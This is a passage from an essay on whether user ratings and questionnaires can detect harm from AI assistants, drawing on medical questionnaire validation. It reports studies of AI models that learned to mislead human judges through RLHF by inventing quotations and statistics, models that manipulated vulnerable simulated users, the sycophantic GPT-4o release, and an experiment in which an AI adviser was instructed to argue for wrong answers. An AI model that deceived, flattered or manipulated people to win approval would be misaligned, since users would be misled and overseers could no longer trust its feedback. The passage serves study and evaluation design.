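An earlier experiment tested how this kind of training affects the people who judge the answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on two tasks with known right answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program. People then judged answers to 250 questions per task, from before and after the training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each story answer,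 and 10 students had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests.

After training, people's approval of the answers rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, although correctness hardly improved. The table gives the error rates for all judgements and for wrong answers alone. The researchers trained the story model in two ways, once on earlier evaluators' judgements of similar arguments and once on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models.

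| Task and source of reward | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Story questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 31.3% before, 45.7% after | 29.6% before, 47.9% after |

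Guessing between two choices would give an error rate of 50%, so the readers in the first row ended up doing worse than guessing. Their sensitivity to wrong answers fell from 59% to 35%. The trained model invented more believable quotations and statistics and was less likely to contradict itself. After training, the programs were harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so lack of effort doesn't explain the change.

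These results need a large caveat. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the ICLR conference's blog, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it had cut the stories so short that the model couldn't have worked out the right answer in about 87% of cases. The reward model hadn't seen the story at all. Under those conditions, training could reward the model only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story in the Chatbot Arena version and switched to a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

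They did not repeat the part with human judges, the programming task, or the story questions with the other reward, although they found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems. So the experiment still shows that people found it harder to judge these particular models' answers, but it is poor evidence that ordinary training has this effect. It may fairly represent what happens when neither the assistant nor the rater has enough information to tell what is true, which also happens outside the laboratory.

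### Training on users' own reactions

Chandna and his co-authors accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and they distinguish paid annotators, who follow guidelines and have no stake in the answer, from users, who are often asking about their own lives. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on simulated users' feedback and found that the models learned to manipulate the users who were vulnerable to it while behaving well with the rest.

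Meta has tried training on feedback from real users, as Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. The feedback was the heart that people can add to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot, which they do for about one reply in a thousand. The team trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these hearts, then trained three versions of an assistant. All three were rewarded for helpfulness and safety. Two were also rewarded for predicted hearts, one with a small weight and the other with a larger one. The team then randomly assigned users to the three versions.

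The version that put more weight on hearts got 28% more of them than the version that ignored them, and the version with the small weight got 9.7% more. Both scored lower on helpfulness and safety in automated tests, partly because people rarely give a heart to a refusal, even when refusing is right, so the reward model had learned to give refusals lower scores. Removing such examples from the data barely helped. The assistant also became more bubbly, and with too much weight on hearts it could end its replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The experiment shows that training on hearts raised user approval while lowering a separate measure of safety. It doesn't show that anyone was worse off, because the safety scores came from a model and didn't measure injury to users.

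The April 2025 version of GPT-4o, which flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, is a less clear example. OpenAI had trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but had also made other changes, including to its memory. The company believes the ratings and the other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, so no one can tell how much the ratings contributed on their own.

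The case is clearer evidence about using ratings to decide on a release. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in a small test liked it, and the company launched it. Three days later, OpenAI began to withdraw the update. In its first public account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

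### Do raters really prefer agreement?

Work from late 2026 suggests that the general story about training is too simple. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large collections of human preferences, using a language model to judge whether the user's claim was right and how agreeable each answer was. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

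| Preference data | All claims | Correct factual claims | Wrong moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (website users) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Overall, people preferred agreement only slightly, and often when the user was right, in which case agreeing is good service. Chatbot Arena was the exception, because its voters preferred agreement most strongly when the user was wrong about a moral question or a dispute with someone. Their general preference for agreement was also about twice as large when the stakes were high. Of the three groups, these voters are the most similar to users who click thumbs up or down, because they vote on answers to their own questions. This pattern fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues, although the three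 collections also differ in their topics and in the models that wrote the answers.

Preference data may not be the main source of sycophancy either. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models at each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Before training a model on preferences, developers teach it to imitate example answers. By the end of that stage, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, and lowered it in another four.

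However, larger models that had already been through preference training wrote many of the example answers, so some of the sycophancy in the examples may have come from earlier human ratings. The measurement is also disputed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that counting how often a model changes its answer under pressure mixes up the strength of the user's influence with how firmly the model held its original answer. Later training changes the model's firmness far more than it changes the user's influence. One of the three measures Yang and colleagues used is such a count.

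Training on ratings doesn't always widen the gap between approval and safety. Training on hearts from Meta's users widened it, but in small open models trained on standard preference data the effect was weak, sometimes widening the gap and sometimes narrowing it.

### Better questions and safer uses

Defenders of patient surveys reply that flaws in satisfaction scores do not discredit everything patients report. None of the five questions in the mortality studies asked whether treatment had hurt anyone, so it is unsurprising that the answers did not track deaths. The interviews that uncovered unrecorded injuries in Massachusetts asked patients about problems directly. Hays argues that patients are the best source of information on things like how well a doctor communicated, and that surveys should complement technical measures of care.

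The same applies to assistants. Two weeks later, a message asking the man on the blood thinner whether he took the ibuprofen and what happened next could reveal harm that his thumbs-up didn't. But even a specific question can't detect a false belief that the user still holds.

Another reply is that a measure can be useful for monitoring even if it is unsafe as a training target. Wen and colleagues appeal to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less accurate once people optimise for it. Meta's reward model worked well when nobody was training on it. Across ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had not trained directly for hearts, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. The scores predict approval rather than harm, and Han and colleagues recommend using the model only alongside separate checks on safety and accuracy. OpenAI's monitoring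 after the GPT-4o launch also included user feedback, and within days the company could see that something was wrong.

In practice, it is hard to separate monitoring from optimisation. A company that tests ten versions of an assistant and releases the best-rated one is optimising for ratings, though more slowly than by training on them. Shapira and colleagues applied the same kind of selection to single replies, and found that picking the highest-scoring one increased agreement with users' mistakes wherever the reward favoured it. A company could reduce this problem by letting bad ratings block a release but never treating good ratings as evidence that a version is safe.

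## The case for questionnaires validated as in medicine

Patients' answers revealed hidden injuries when the questions were about injuries, but not when they were about satisfaction. On the third view, researchers should therefore ask what a particular questionnaire measures, which they can learn only by testing it, rather than whether to believe users.

Medicine has standard ways to test the questionnaires on which patients report their own health, called patient-reported outcome measures (PROMs). The latest standards from COSMIN, a research initiative, are in Mokkink, Elsman and Terwee's *COSMIN guideline for systematic reviews of patient-reported outcome measures version 2.0* (2024), which lists nine properties to check and a pass mark for each. *Patient-Focused Drug Development* (2025), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, describes the evidence the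 agency wants before a company uses patients' answers to show what a drug does.

Many medical questionnaires fail. Mokkink and colleagues cite a review that found 54 diabetes-specific questionnaires on quality of life, and only 27% of them asked suitable questions.

### How medicine tests a questionnaire

The US National Cancer Institute developed PRO-CTCAE so that patients could report the side effects of cancer treatment themselves. According to *Dutch translation and linguistic validation of the U.S. National Cancer Institute's Patient-Reported*, PRO-CTCAE has 124 questions about 78 side effects, covering details such as how often a symptom occurred, how bad it was and how much it interfered with daily life.

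Developers of medical questionnaires first decide what to measure, who will answer and what the scores are for. The PRO-CTCAE questionnaire is based on the list that doctors use to record harm in cancer trials. According to *Linguistic validation of the simplified Chinese version of the US National Cancer*, the current list has 790 kinds of adverse event, and the questionnaire covers the 78 that are symptoms patients can report. Patients can feel nausea but not a drop in their white blood cell count, so doctors still have to look for most kinds of harm themselves.

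The questions must then be relevant, cover everything important and mean the same to patients as to researchers. Mokkink and colleagues call this content validity and consider it a questionnaire's most important property. If strong evidence shows that a questionnaire lacks it, they see no need to test its other properties. The FDA recommends cognitive interviews, in which people explain how they understood each question and arrived at their answer. Interviews about the question "Did you feel safe?" might show that one chatbot user was thinking about privacy and another about swearing.

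The period a question covers matters too, and the FDA wants it short enough to limit memory errors. PRO-CTCAE normally asks about the past seven days. *Reliability and validity of PRO-CTCAE® daily reporting with a 24-hour recall period* (Lee, Basch and colleagues, 2023) tested a daily version.

Internal consistency is the degree to which answers to related questions go together. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha, and COSMIN's pass mark is 0.70. For k questions with an average correlation of r, it is roughly:

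alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Two questions with a correlation of 0.5 have an alpha of 0.67, and ten such questions have an alpha of 0.91. A developer can therefore raise alpha just by asking the same thing in more ways. A high alpha shows that the questions have something in common, but not what it is.

Test–retest reliability is how consistently people give the same answers when nothing has changed. In *Validity and Reliability of the US National Cancer Institute's Patient-Reported Outcomes Version* (2015), some of the 975 patients filled in PRO-CTCAE again one business day later. COSMIN's pass mark is again 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement. Reliability varies across translations and adaptations. The median was 0.85 in *Validity and reliability of the simplified Chinese patient-reported outcomes version*, but the average was only 0.63 in *The Japanese version of the National Cancer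 Institute's patient-reported outcomes version*. In *Development and validation of a customised PRO-CTCAE scale for adult-type diffuse gliomas*, a version for people with brain tumours, 47 of 53 questions passed, and the six that failed included those on taste changes and shortness of breath. These results support COSMIN's rule that each version counts as a new questionnaire.

To test construct validity, researchers predict how the scores should relate to other measures, and the COSMIN criteria require at least 75% of the results to match the predictions. The Chinese study compared PRO-CTCAE with the matching parts of an established quality-of-life questionnaire. Every correlation was above 0.60 except the one for fatigue, which was 0.49.

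Criterion validity is agreement with the best independent measure available, and the COSMIN threshold is a correlation of at least 0.70. For a yes-or-no outcome such as harm, the threshold is instead an area under the curve of at least 0.70. This is the probability that a randomly chosen harmed person scores worse than a randomly chosen unharmed one, so guessing would give 0.50. The Japanese study reports correlations of 0.56 to 0.76 as criterion validity, but it compared PRO-CTCAE with the same quality-of-life questionnaire, which is also a self-report.

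Scores should also change when the patient's condition does, a property called responsiveness. *Psychometric Evaluation of the PRO-CTCAE Average Composite Score* found that changes in an average score matched patients' judgements of whether they had got better or worse.

Finally, researchers need to know the smallest change that matters to patients and whether the questionnaire can detect it. The smallest change in one person's score that is unlikely to be random error is:

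1.96 × √2 × standard deviation × √(1 − test–retest reliability)

If scores on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 20 and a reliability of 0.85, one person's score must change by about 21 points before the change can be distinguished from random error. If patients care about a change of 10 points, the questionnaire is too imprecise to track one person. It could still track a group, because the random error in the average change of 100 people is a tenth as large.

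PRO-CTCAE can do without a strong test of criterion validity because patients are the best judges of their own nausea. For bad advice, criterion validity is the most important step, because users often can't judge the advice best themselves. A company that copied only the steps that matter most for nausea could end up with a consistent and stable questionnaire that measures only how safe users feel.

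### A good scale for trust

Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust in AI-Generated Health Advice (TAIGHA) Scale and Short Version (TAIGHA-S)*, took several of these steps to develop a questionnaire about AI. They had GPT-4.1, a language model, write 60 statements, then used software to narrow these to 28 and experts' ratings to narrow those to 10. Five statements, such as "I feel positive about relying on the AI's advice", are about trust, and the other five are about distrust.

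The scale was tested on 385 people in Britain. Each person read one of 27 descriptions of symptoms and chose between emergency care, an ordinary appointment and self-care. They then saw advice from an AI model, chose again and filled in the scale.

| Property | COSMIN pass mark | TAIGHA |
|---|---|---|
| Content validity | Relevant, complete and understood | 10 experts rated relevance and 30 lay people rated clarity |
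| Internal consistency | Alpha of 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Test–retest reliability | 0.70 | No test, since people filled it in once |
| Construct validity | 75% of results match predictions | Correlation of 0.67 with an older trust scale and at most 0.25 with unrelated measures |
| Criterion validity | Correlation of 0.70 | 0.37 between trust and following the advice |
| Responsiveness | 75% of results match predictions | No test, for the same reason |

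The alpha of 0.95 implies an average correlation of about 0.66 between the ten statements, once answers to the distrust statements are reverse-scored, which is good evidence that the statements measure something in common. The weakest part of the questionnaire's development is probably the work with lay people, who rated the clarity of each statement on a four-point scale. These ratings are quicker to collect than cognitive interviews but less likely to reveal that two people read a statement differently.

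Kopka and colleagues measured reliance by recording whether people switched from their first choice when the advice differed from it. The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other. Here the correlation is 0.37, so the share is about 14%. The other 86% comes from other things, such as what people already knew about the symptoms. The confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.22 to 0.50, so the true share could be anywhere from 5% to 25%.

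This is better than the older trust scale, whose correlation of 0.26 with following the advice corresponds to about 7% of the variance. The comparison with COSMIN's pass mark is slightly unfair, because switching is a yes-or-no outcome and even a perfect trust scale could hardly correlate above 0.8 with it. Kopka and colleagues say that the scale has limited power to predict behaviour and advise researchers to measure behaviour too.

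Even if the scale predicted reliance perfectly, it wouldn't measure harm. Someone who switched from self-care to the emergency department counted as relying on the advice whether or not the emergency was real. People with high trust are more likely to benefit when the advice is right and more likely to be hurt when it is wrong, so the score alone can't be used to distinguish benefit from harm.

One of the distrust statements, "I think following the AI's advice could pose health risks", measures whether the user expects harm, not whether harm occurred. The man on the blood thinner would have disagreed with it on the day he got the AI's answer. The FDA judges validity by whether the evidence supports a particular use of the scores. Kopka and colleagues provide reasonable evidence for using TAIGHA to measure trust, but none for using it to measure harm, which it was not designed to do.

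### Opinions about risk

Questions about risk have a similar limitation. In *Safety Perceptions of Generative AI Conversational Agents*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 123 Americans about how much they trusted chatbots, how fair they found them and how likely they thought various bad outputs were. Respondents estimated how likely a chatbot was to produce outputs that "cause real-world harm" through incorrect information on subjects such as medicine, but did not say whether such an output had harmed them.

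The researchers statistically sorted people into three groups. In the group with high trust and the lowest perceived risk, 75% used chatbots more than once a week, compared with 41% in the most sceptical group. Frequent users may have learned from experience that chatbots are mostly safe, or they may have stopped noticing mistakes. People with bad experiences may also have cut back, leaving mostly contented people among the frequent users. A single survey can't separate these explanations, so the low risk ratings of frequent users are weak evidence that chatbots are safe.

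The survey was an early attempt, and Tolsdorf and colleagues say its questions need further validation. They borrowed a four-part trust scale but dropped the part about competence because people's answers to those questions weren't consistent with each other when asked about chatbots. They also left out the risks of chatbots seeming human, which can lead to overreliance, because people may not notice this happening to them. That was sensible for a self-report questionnaire, but it means that low risk scores aren't evidence that this harm is absent.

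All 44 people in the low-risk group gave the lowest possible answer to every question about offensive language, which is called a floor effect. If chatbots became more polite, these people's scores could not fall any further, so the questionnaire would not detect the improvement. A ceiling effect is the same problem at the top of a scale.

### When nobody's rating falls

Adnan, Manjunath and Khare (2026), in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory*, tested an AI system that warns people about scams. Forty-five people answered four questions before and after a guided session with the system. Average trust in AI safety advice rose from 3.89 to 4.60 out of 5, and average confidence in their own judgement rose from 3.42 to 4.33. None of the 180 ratings across the four questions fell, although ordinary measurement error should have lowered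 a few, however good the system was.

Adnan and colleagues called the uniformity suspicious. Participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted (a demand effect) or tended to agree with whatever the form said (acquiescence). The researchers also suggest a ceiling effect, but this seems less likely because ratings near the top of a scale have more room to fall than to rise.

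Better designs can reduce these problems. TAIGHA includes statements of both trust and distrust, so someone who agreed with everything would score high on both and be easy to spot. To reduce expectation bias, which is similar to a demand effect, the FDA recommends randomised trials in which people don't know which treatment they are getting. Adnan and colleagues could have given half their participants a version that issued warnings at random. If trust had risen just as much in that group, the ratings could not have been measuring the quality of the warnings.

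Participants' answers about particular warnings varied much more than their general ratings. They did not fully agree with 34% of the scam warnings. When they rejected a warning outright, they still chose a safe action 67% of the time, but continued the conversation 21% of the time. Questions about specific events therefore provided information that the general ratings did not.

### How to check reports against harm

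None of these three studies checked a questionnaire against harm. A study that did so would have to start with one kind of harm, such as injury from wrong advice about medicines. The researchers would interview people who had been through it, write questions about events and test the wording in cognitive interviews. The questions might include these:

- In the past month, did you start, stop or change a medicine after asking an AI assistant about it?
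- What did you take, and for how long?
- Did you have any new symptoms or need medical care afterwards?

People can answer such questions correctly without knowing that they were harmed. The man on the blood thinner could report the ibuprofen and the bleeding without connecting them, and a pharmacist reading his answers would see the connection. The questions also need to cover how serious the events were. The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, reports that 938 of 940 patients in the 2015 PRO-CTCAE study had at least one symptom, so asking only whether they had any would hardly have distinguished between them.

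The researchers would then need harmed users who had not complained. If they recruited people through complaint forms, everyone in the harmed group would already have noticed the harm, and the questionnaire's sensitivity would look far too high. They could search transcripts, with users' permission, for wrong advice about medicines and contact the users who received it, whether or not they had reported anything. They would also need a random sample of other users, because some advice is dangerous only given facts the user never typed.

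To estimate a sensitivity of about 60% to within 10 percentage points, the researchers would need roughly 90 harmed users. If one user in 200 had been harmed, a random sample alone would have to include about 18,000 people to find that many.

For the reference standard, two clinicians could read each person's transcript and medical records without seeing their questionnaire answers. Each would judge independently whether the advice was wrong, whether the person followed it and whether it probably left them worse off. A third clinician would settle disagreements, and the researchers would publish how often these occurred. The clinicians would also have to review people whose answers raised no concern, because otherwise nobody could count the harms the questionnaire missed.

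A validation study should choose its harmless cases as carefully as its harmful ones. In Adnan and colleagues' tests, the scam detector raised false alarms on 2.7% of ordinary conversations but 6.6% of harmless conversations written to resemble scams. A study of medicines should likewise include people who asked about ibuprofen and could safely take it, or it will overestimate the questionnaire's specificity.

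The researchers could then report sensitivity and specificity, each with a confidence interval, for both the questionnaire and the thumbs ratings on the same conversations. That would show whether the questionnaire detected more harm than the ratings already did. They should also repeat the study with new users, since a questionnaire usually performs best on the people whose answers its developers used to design it.

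Adnan and colleagues did something a little like this in a separate study, in which 100 people judged 12 conversations without help from the AI. The researchers knew which ones were scams. People recognised 73.5% of the scams but cleared only 49.5% of the harmless conversations. The second figure overstates their suspicion, because "not sure" counted as a wrong answer and made up about a fifth of all responses. They were also judging strangers' conversations with human scammers, which may be easier than recognising harm in their own conversations with a helpful assistant.

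### Is harm something people can feel?

A reasonable objection to borrowing methods from medicine is that harm from an assistant is unlike pain. Patients feel pain as a single sensation that lasts long enough to ask about. Harm from an assistant could be a bleeding stomach, a lost friendship or a false belief, and users can't feel some of these harms. Someone who has suffered one isn't especially likely to have suffered the others, so the answers don't reflect a single quantity.

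Medical questionnaires already measure things that are not single sensations, which answers the first part of this objection. The FDA distinguishes questionnaires whose answers all reflect one underlying condition from those whose questions together define the thing they measure. Its example of the second kind is a list of basic daily activities, such as dressing and eating. The answers don't need to correlate, but the developers must justify their choice of activities and how they add up the answers. Mokkink and colleagues say that for questionnaires like this, internal consistency is irrelevant and content validity is even more important. PRO-CTCAE also has separate questions for each side effect.

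A list of harmful events could work the same way, but combining them into one score would be difficult. Someone would have to decide how many ruined friendships are as bad as a stomach bleed, and users would probably disagree. It seems better to report each harm separately, as doctors do with nausea and hair loss.

Harms that nobody feels are a bigger problem, and medicine leaves most of those to doctors' tests and examinations. When patients can't report for themselves, the FDA recommends asking someone else to report what they can see. For example, a parent can report that a baby is crying, but not how much pain the baby is in. The FDA discourages questionnaires that ask a relative to answer as if they were the patient.

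The same rule would suit users whose delusions an assistant has encouraged. A man's sister, for example, could report that he had stopped going to work and was talking to a chatbot all night, without having to guess what he believed. Relatives' answers would need their own validation, and users who live alone may have nobody who could report on them.

A company can also change how its assistant behaves overnight, whereas a symptom such as nausea stays much the same for decades. The new version may cause harms that the old questionnaire doesn't cover, so researchers would have to keep interviewing users and adding questions. After a major update, they would also need to repeat at least part of the comparison with the clinicians' judgements.

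## Can users tell when a confident answer is wrong?

The three views disagree about how much users notice, and the hardest case is the confident error, a wrong answer that an assistant states fluently and with certainty. If users are good witnesses, they should eventually find out that the answer was wrong. If ratings miss harm, users will miss most of these errors and leave satisfied. On the third view, whether users report the error depends on what the form asks and what they have learned by the time they fill it in.

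### Four wrong answers in a row

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving psychology students an adviser designed to be wrong some of the time. The students first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and said how confident they were. One question was which is smoother, a billiard ball or the Earth shrunk to the same size. The students got 49% right, about the same as guessing.

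Each student then discussed five of the questions with the adviser, GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI. It had hidden instructions to argue for a particular answer and was allowed to make things up. The students knew only that the adviser "may not always be correct".

The first four conversations were about questions the student had answered very confidently, two correctly and two incorrectly. The adviser was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer in all four conversations, in two or in none. In each case, it agreed with the student twice and disagreed twice, so students couldn't judge its accuracy by how often it agreed with them. The fifth conversation was about a question the student had been unsure of, and the adviser always argued against the student's answer. Afterwards, students rated from 1 to 7 how often the adviser had said things that were wrong.

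In the first experiment, 123 students saw the right answer after every conversation. In the second, 128 students never saw it.

| Adviser in the first four conversations | Error rating with feedback | Error rating without feedback | Students who took its side in the fifth, with feedback | Students who took its side in the fifth, without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 3.0 | 3.0 | 95% | 90% |
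| Right half the time | 4.6 | 4.0 | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 5.6 | 4.0 | 61% | 89% |

With feedback, students' ratings put the three advisers in the right order. Without it, students noticed a problem with the two bad advisers but gave them the same score, although one had been wrong twice as often. Their behaviour didn't distinguish between the advisers. An adviser that had just been wrong four times in a row won the fifth argument as often as one that had been right four times.

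The two experiments took place at different times, so the students might have differed in some other way. In a third experiment, Jones and colleagues therefore randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. The fifth question was now the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, 67% of students gave up their correct answer when the adviser had been right until then, and 21% did when it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference small enough to be chance.

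The adviser's arguments seem to have caused much of this. Some students in the third experiment got only a one-line message that named one answer as correct and gave no reasons. Across all the groups, 17% of students gave in to this message, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation.

### How much of the signal comes from outside

Jones and colleagues don't report how much the error ratings varied, but the statistics for a similar question on the same form imply a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. If the error ratings varied by the same amount, using them to tell the always-wrong adviser from the always-right one would give an area under the curve of about 0.88 with feedback and 0.67 without. Guessing would give 0.50, and COSMIN's pass mark is 0.70.

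On this rough estimate, more than half of the information the company got from the ratings would come from the answers on the screen, including all the information that distinguishes the always-wrong adviser from the half-wrong one.

Even the 0.67 may be too high. In the third experiment, students without feedback gave the good and bad advisers similar error ratings. They did rate the bad adviser as more likely to have misled them deliberately, but students in the second experiment had shown no clear difference on that question. Students noticed some difference between the advisers both times, but it appeared in their answers to a different question each time, which makes it hard to design a form that would detect it.

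The weak signal probably came from the few errors that students spotted by themselves. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, students who were contradicted by the adviser held out against 47% of the always-wrong adviser's claims and 17% of the always-right adviser's. But the always-wrong adviser disagreed with each student only twice. In the other two conversations, it confirmed a mistake the student had already made, which gave the student no reason to object. After four conversations, students therefore still disputed an average of about one answer from the always-wrong adviser, compared with about a third of an answer from the always-right one.

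The students could report when they disagreed with the adviser, but disagreement only partly matches error. A student who kept rejecting a true claim would also have counted it against the adviser. The students' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right, since 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. However, the researchers had picked questions that people tend to get wrong, so people's firm beliefs are probably more reliable in everyday life.

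Knowledge did help students who had it. Pooling all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that when people were 90% confident in their own answer, the AI adviser was 17 percentage points more likely to persuade them with a true claim than with a false one. At 50% confidence, the gap was about one point. This makes user reports less reliable, because people mostly ask an assistant about things they are unsure of, as the man on the blood thinner did when he asked about ibuprofen.

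Students who rejected a false claim didn't come to distrust the adviser that made it. Jones and colleagues suggest that they were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Real users may also ignore a bad answer without coming to distrust the assistant, and so not report it.

### Mistaken or misleading?

On the form, students also rated how likely it was that the adviser had made errors, and how likely it was that someone had instructed it to argue for a wrong answer. Only the second explanation was true, since GPT-4.5 could answer the questions correctly when asked normally. Students who had feedback and an always-wrong adviser rated errors at 5.7 out of 7 and instructions at 5.9. The two ratings were also nearly identical for the other advisers.

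An adviser that believes a wrong answer and one that has been told to defend it can say exactly the same words, so it is hard to blame users for not telling them apart. A complaint form with separate boxes for "made a mistake" and "tried to mislead me" would therefore do little to help a company distinguish the two. If a model were steering users towards a particular product, for instance, many of the complaints might look like reports of ordinary errors.

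### Would real users do better?

According to Jones and colleagues, earlier experiments found that people could learn which human advisers were good without any feedback. In one, by Yaniv and Kleinberger, people guessed the dates of historical events and then saw an adviser's guess, so they could recognize a bad adviser by an absurd date. In another, by Pescetelli and Yeung, people came to trust advisers who confidently agreed with them, which is sensible for anyone who is usually right. The newer experiments removed both clues, because every question had only two answers and the students were wrong about half of the ones they discussed. Someone asking an assistant about their own job would have more clues than the students did.

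Other features of the experiments make it risky to apply the numbers to ordinary users. The participants in the first three were students at one American university with no money at stake. In the first experiment, the average conversation lasted just over a minute, and every student finished all five in one sitting. People deciding about their health or savings would presumably take more care.

OpenAI has since withdrawn GPT-4.5, which was told to win the argument, as ordinary assistants are not. That instruction could have made its errors more or less convincing than natural ones. For example, GPT-4.5 had to argue that a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half its day-ten size on day five. The correct answer is day nine, and GPT-4.5 gave up defending day five in 54% of conversations. A model that was actually mistaken might make an error that is easier to defend.

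The fourth experiment used a newer model, GPT-5, and 263 American adults with an average age of 37. Some of them had a human adviser instead of the AI. The AI won 83% of the first disagreements, and the human advisers won 50%. Participants weren't told whether their adviser was human or AI, but 94% of those with the AI guessed correctly, so part of its advantage may have come from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and check it less. The AI's messages were also about four times as long as the human advisers' messages.

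In the last conversation, human advisers won 65% of arguments when defending the truth and 33% when not. GPT-5 won 78% and 63%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-5 also never abandoned its position in 702 conversations, although the researchers had dropped the sourdough question by then. People may therefore find a false argument easier to recognise when it comes from another person. However, every participant in this experiment received feedback, so the evidence of failure without feedback, which matters most for user reports, still comes only from students.

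### Happier with an invented answer than with none

A user who suspects an error may still rate the answer fairly well. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 American adults 18 questions on everyday subjects with short replies from an AI. Some replies were true and others were believable inventions, such as the claim that American lawyers may bend the truth to protect a client. In four of the five groups, the AI also refused to answer two or four of the questions. Participants rated their satisfaction with every reply from 1 to 5, and the accuracy of every reply except the refusals.

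| Reply | Satisfaction | Perceived accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | About 3.8 | About 3.9 |
| Invented answer | About 3.0 | About 3.1 |
| Refusal | 1.2 to 1.9, depending on the group | No rating |

These people did better than the students without feedback, since on average they rated the invented answers as clearly less accurate. But they knew their task was to judge accuracy, and many of the questions were about common myths, such as whether cracking your knuckles is bad for you, so they may already have heard some of the right answers. Even so, their average rating for the invented answers was slightly above the middle of the accuracy scale.

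The low scores for refusals were a reasonable measure of satisfaction, because every question had a good answer that the AI failed to give. But they are misleading when a company uses them to compare assistants. On these figures, an assistant that made something up whenever it was unsure would score about 3.0 for those replies, even if all of them were false, while a more careful assistant that refused would score less than 2.

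Explaining the refusal helped a little. When the AI refused twice and said it had found too little information or conflicting information, satisfaction with the refusals rose from 1.2 to 1.9. When it refused four times, an explanation made no clear difference.

Participants generally agreed afterwards that it is more ethical for an AI to refuse than to risk giving false information, with an average rating of 4.1 out of 5. Their ratings of the whole system didn't differ significantly between the groups with and without refusals. So a company's findings about refusals depend heavily on whether it asks about a single reply, the whole system or the general principle. None of those questions identifies which replies were false, and only the accuracy rating came close.

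### Medical answers

Most users can't check medical answers themselves. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on a website and had GPT-3, an early language model, answer them too. Four physicians graded the AI's answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy. In the main test, 96 people without medical expertise each read ten question-and-answer pairs, without knowing whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer.

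Participants judged 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers to be valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors'. If calling an answer invalid counts as a user report, the reports had a specificity of 95% but a sensitivity of only 13%. The difference between the two kinds of AI answer may be due to chance, since Shekar and colleagues report a significant difference only between the high-accuracy AI answers and the doctors' answers. Participants also trusted the two kinds of AI answer to a similar degree, rating the high-accuracy ones 4.3 out of 5 and the low-accuracy ones 4.1, and were about equally willing to follow them.

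The sensitivity probably slightly understates how well participants could spot inaccurate answers. An answer counted as low accuracy if most of the physicians marked it "maybe" or worse, so some of these answers may have been vague rather than wrong. The physicians also knew that an AI had written them. In a separate check, physicians who knew the source rated the AI's answers lower than the doctors', while six others who didn't know found no significant difference in accuracy. Participants may therefore have been right to accept some of the "low accuracy" answers.

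The doctors' low score is easier to explain, because several of their replies were badly typed or hard to follow, and participants said they understood the AI's answers better. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. GPT-3 said surgery might help but there was no guarantee. The AI's answer is shorter, and to someone who knows nothing about lungs it seems clearer and suitably cautious.

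These participants were imagining somebody else's illness and couldn't ask a follow-up question. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) let people converse with a model and measured what they decided. They gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of everyday medical problems and asked what kind of care the patient needed and which conditions might explain the symptoms. Three groups had to use a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

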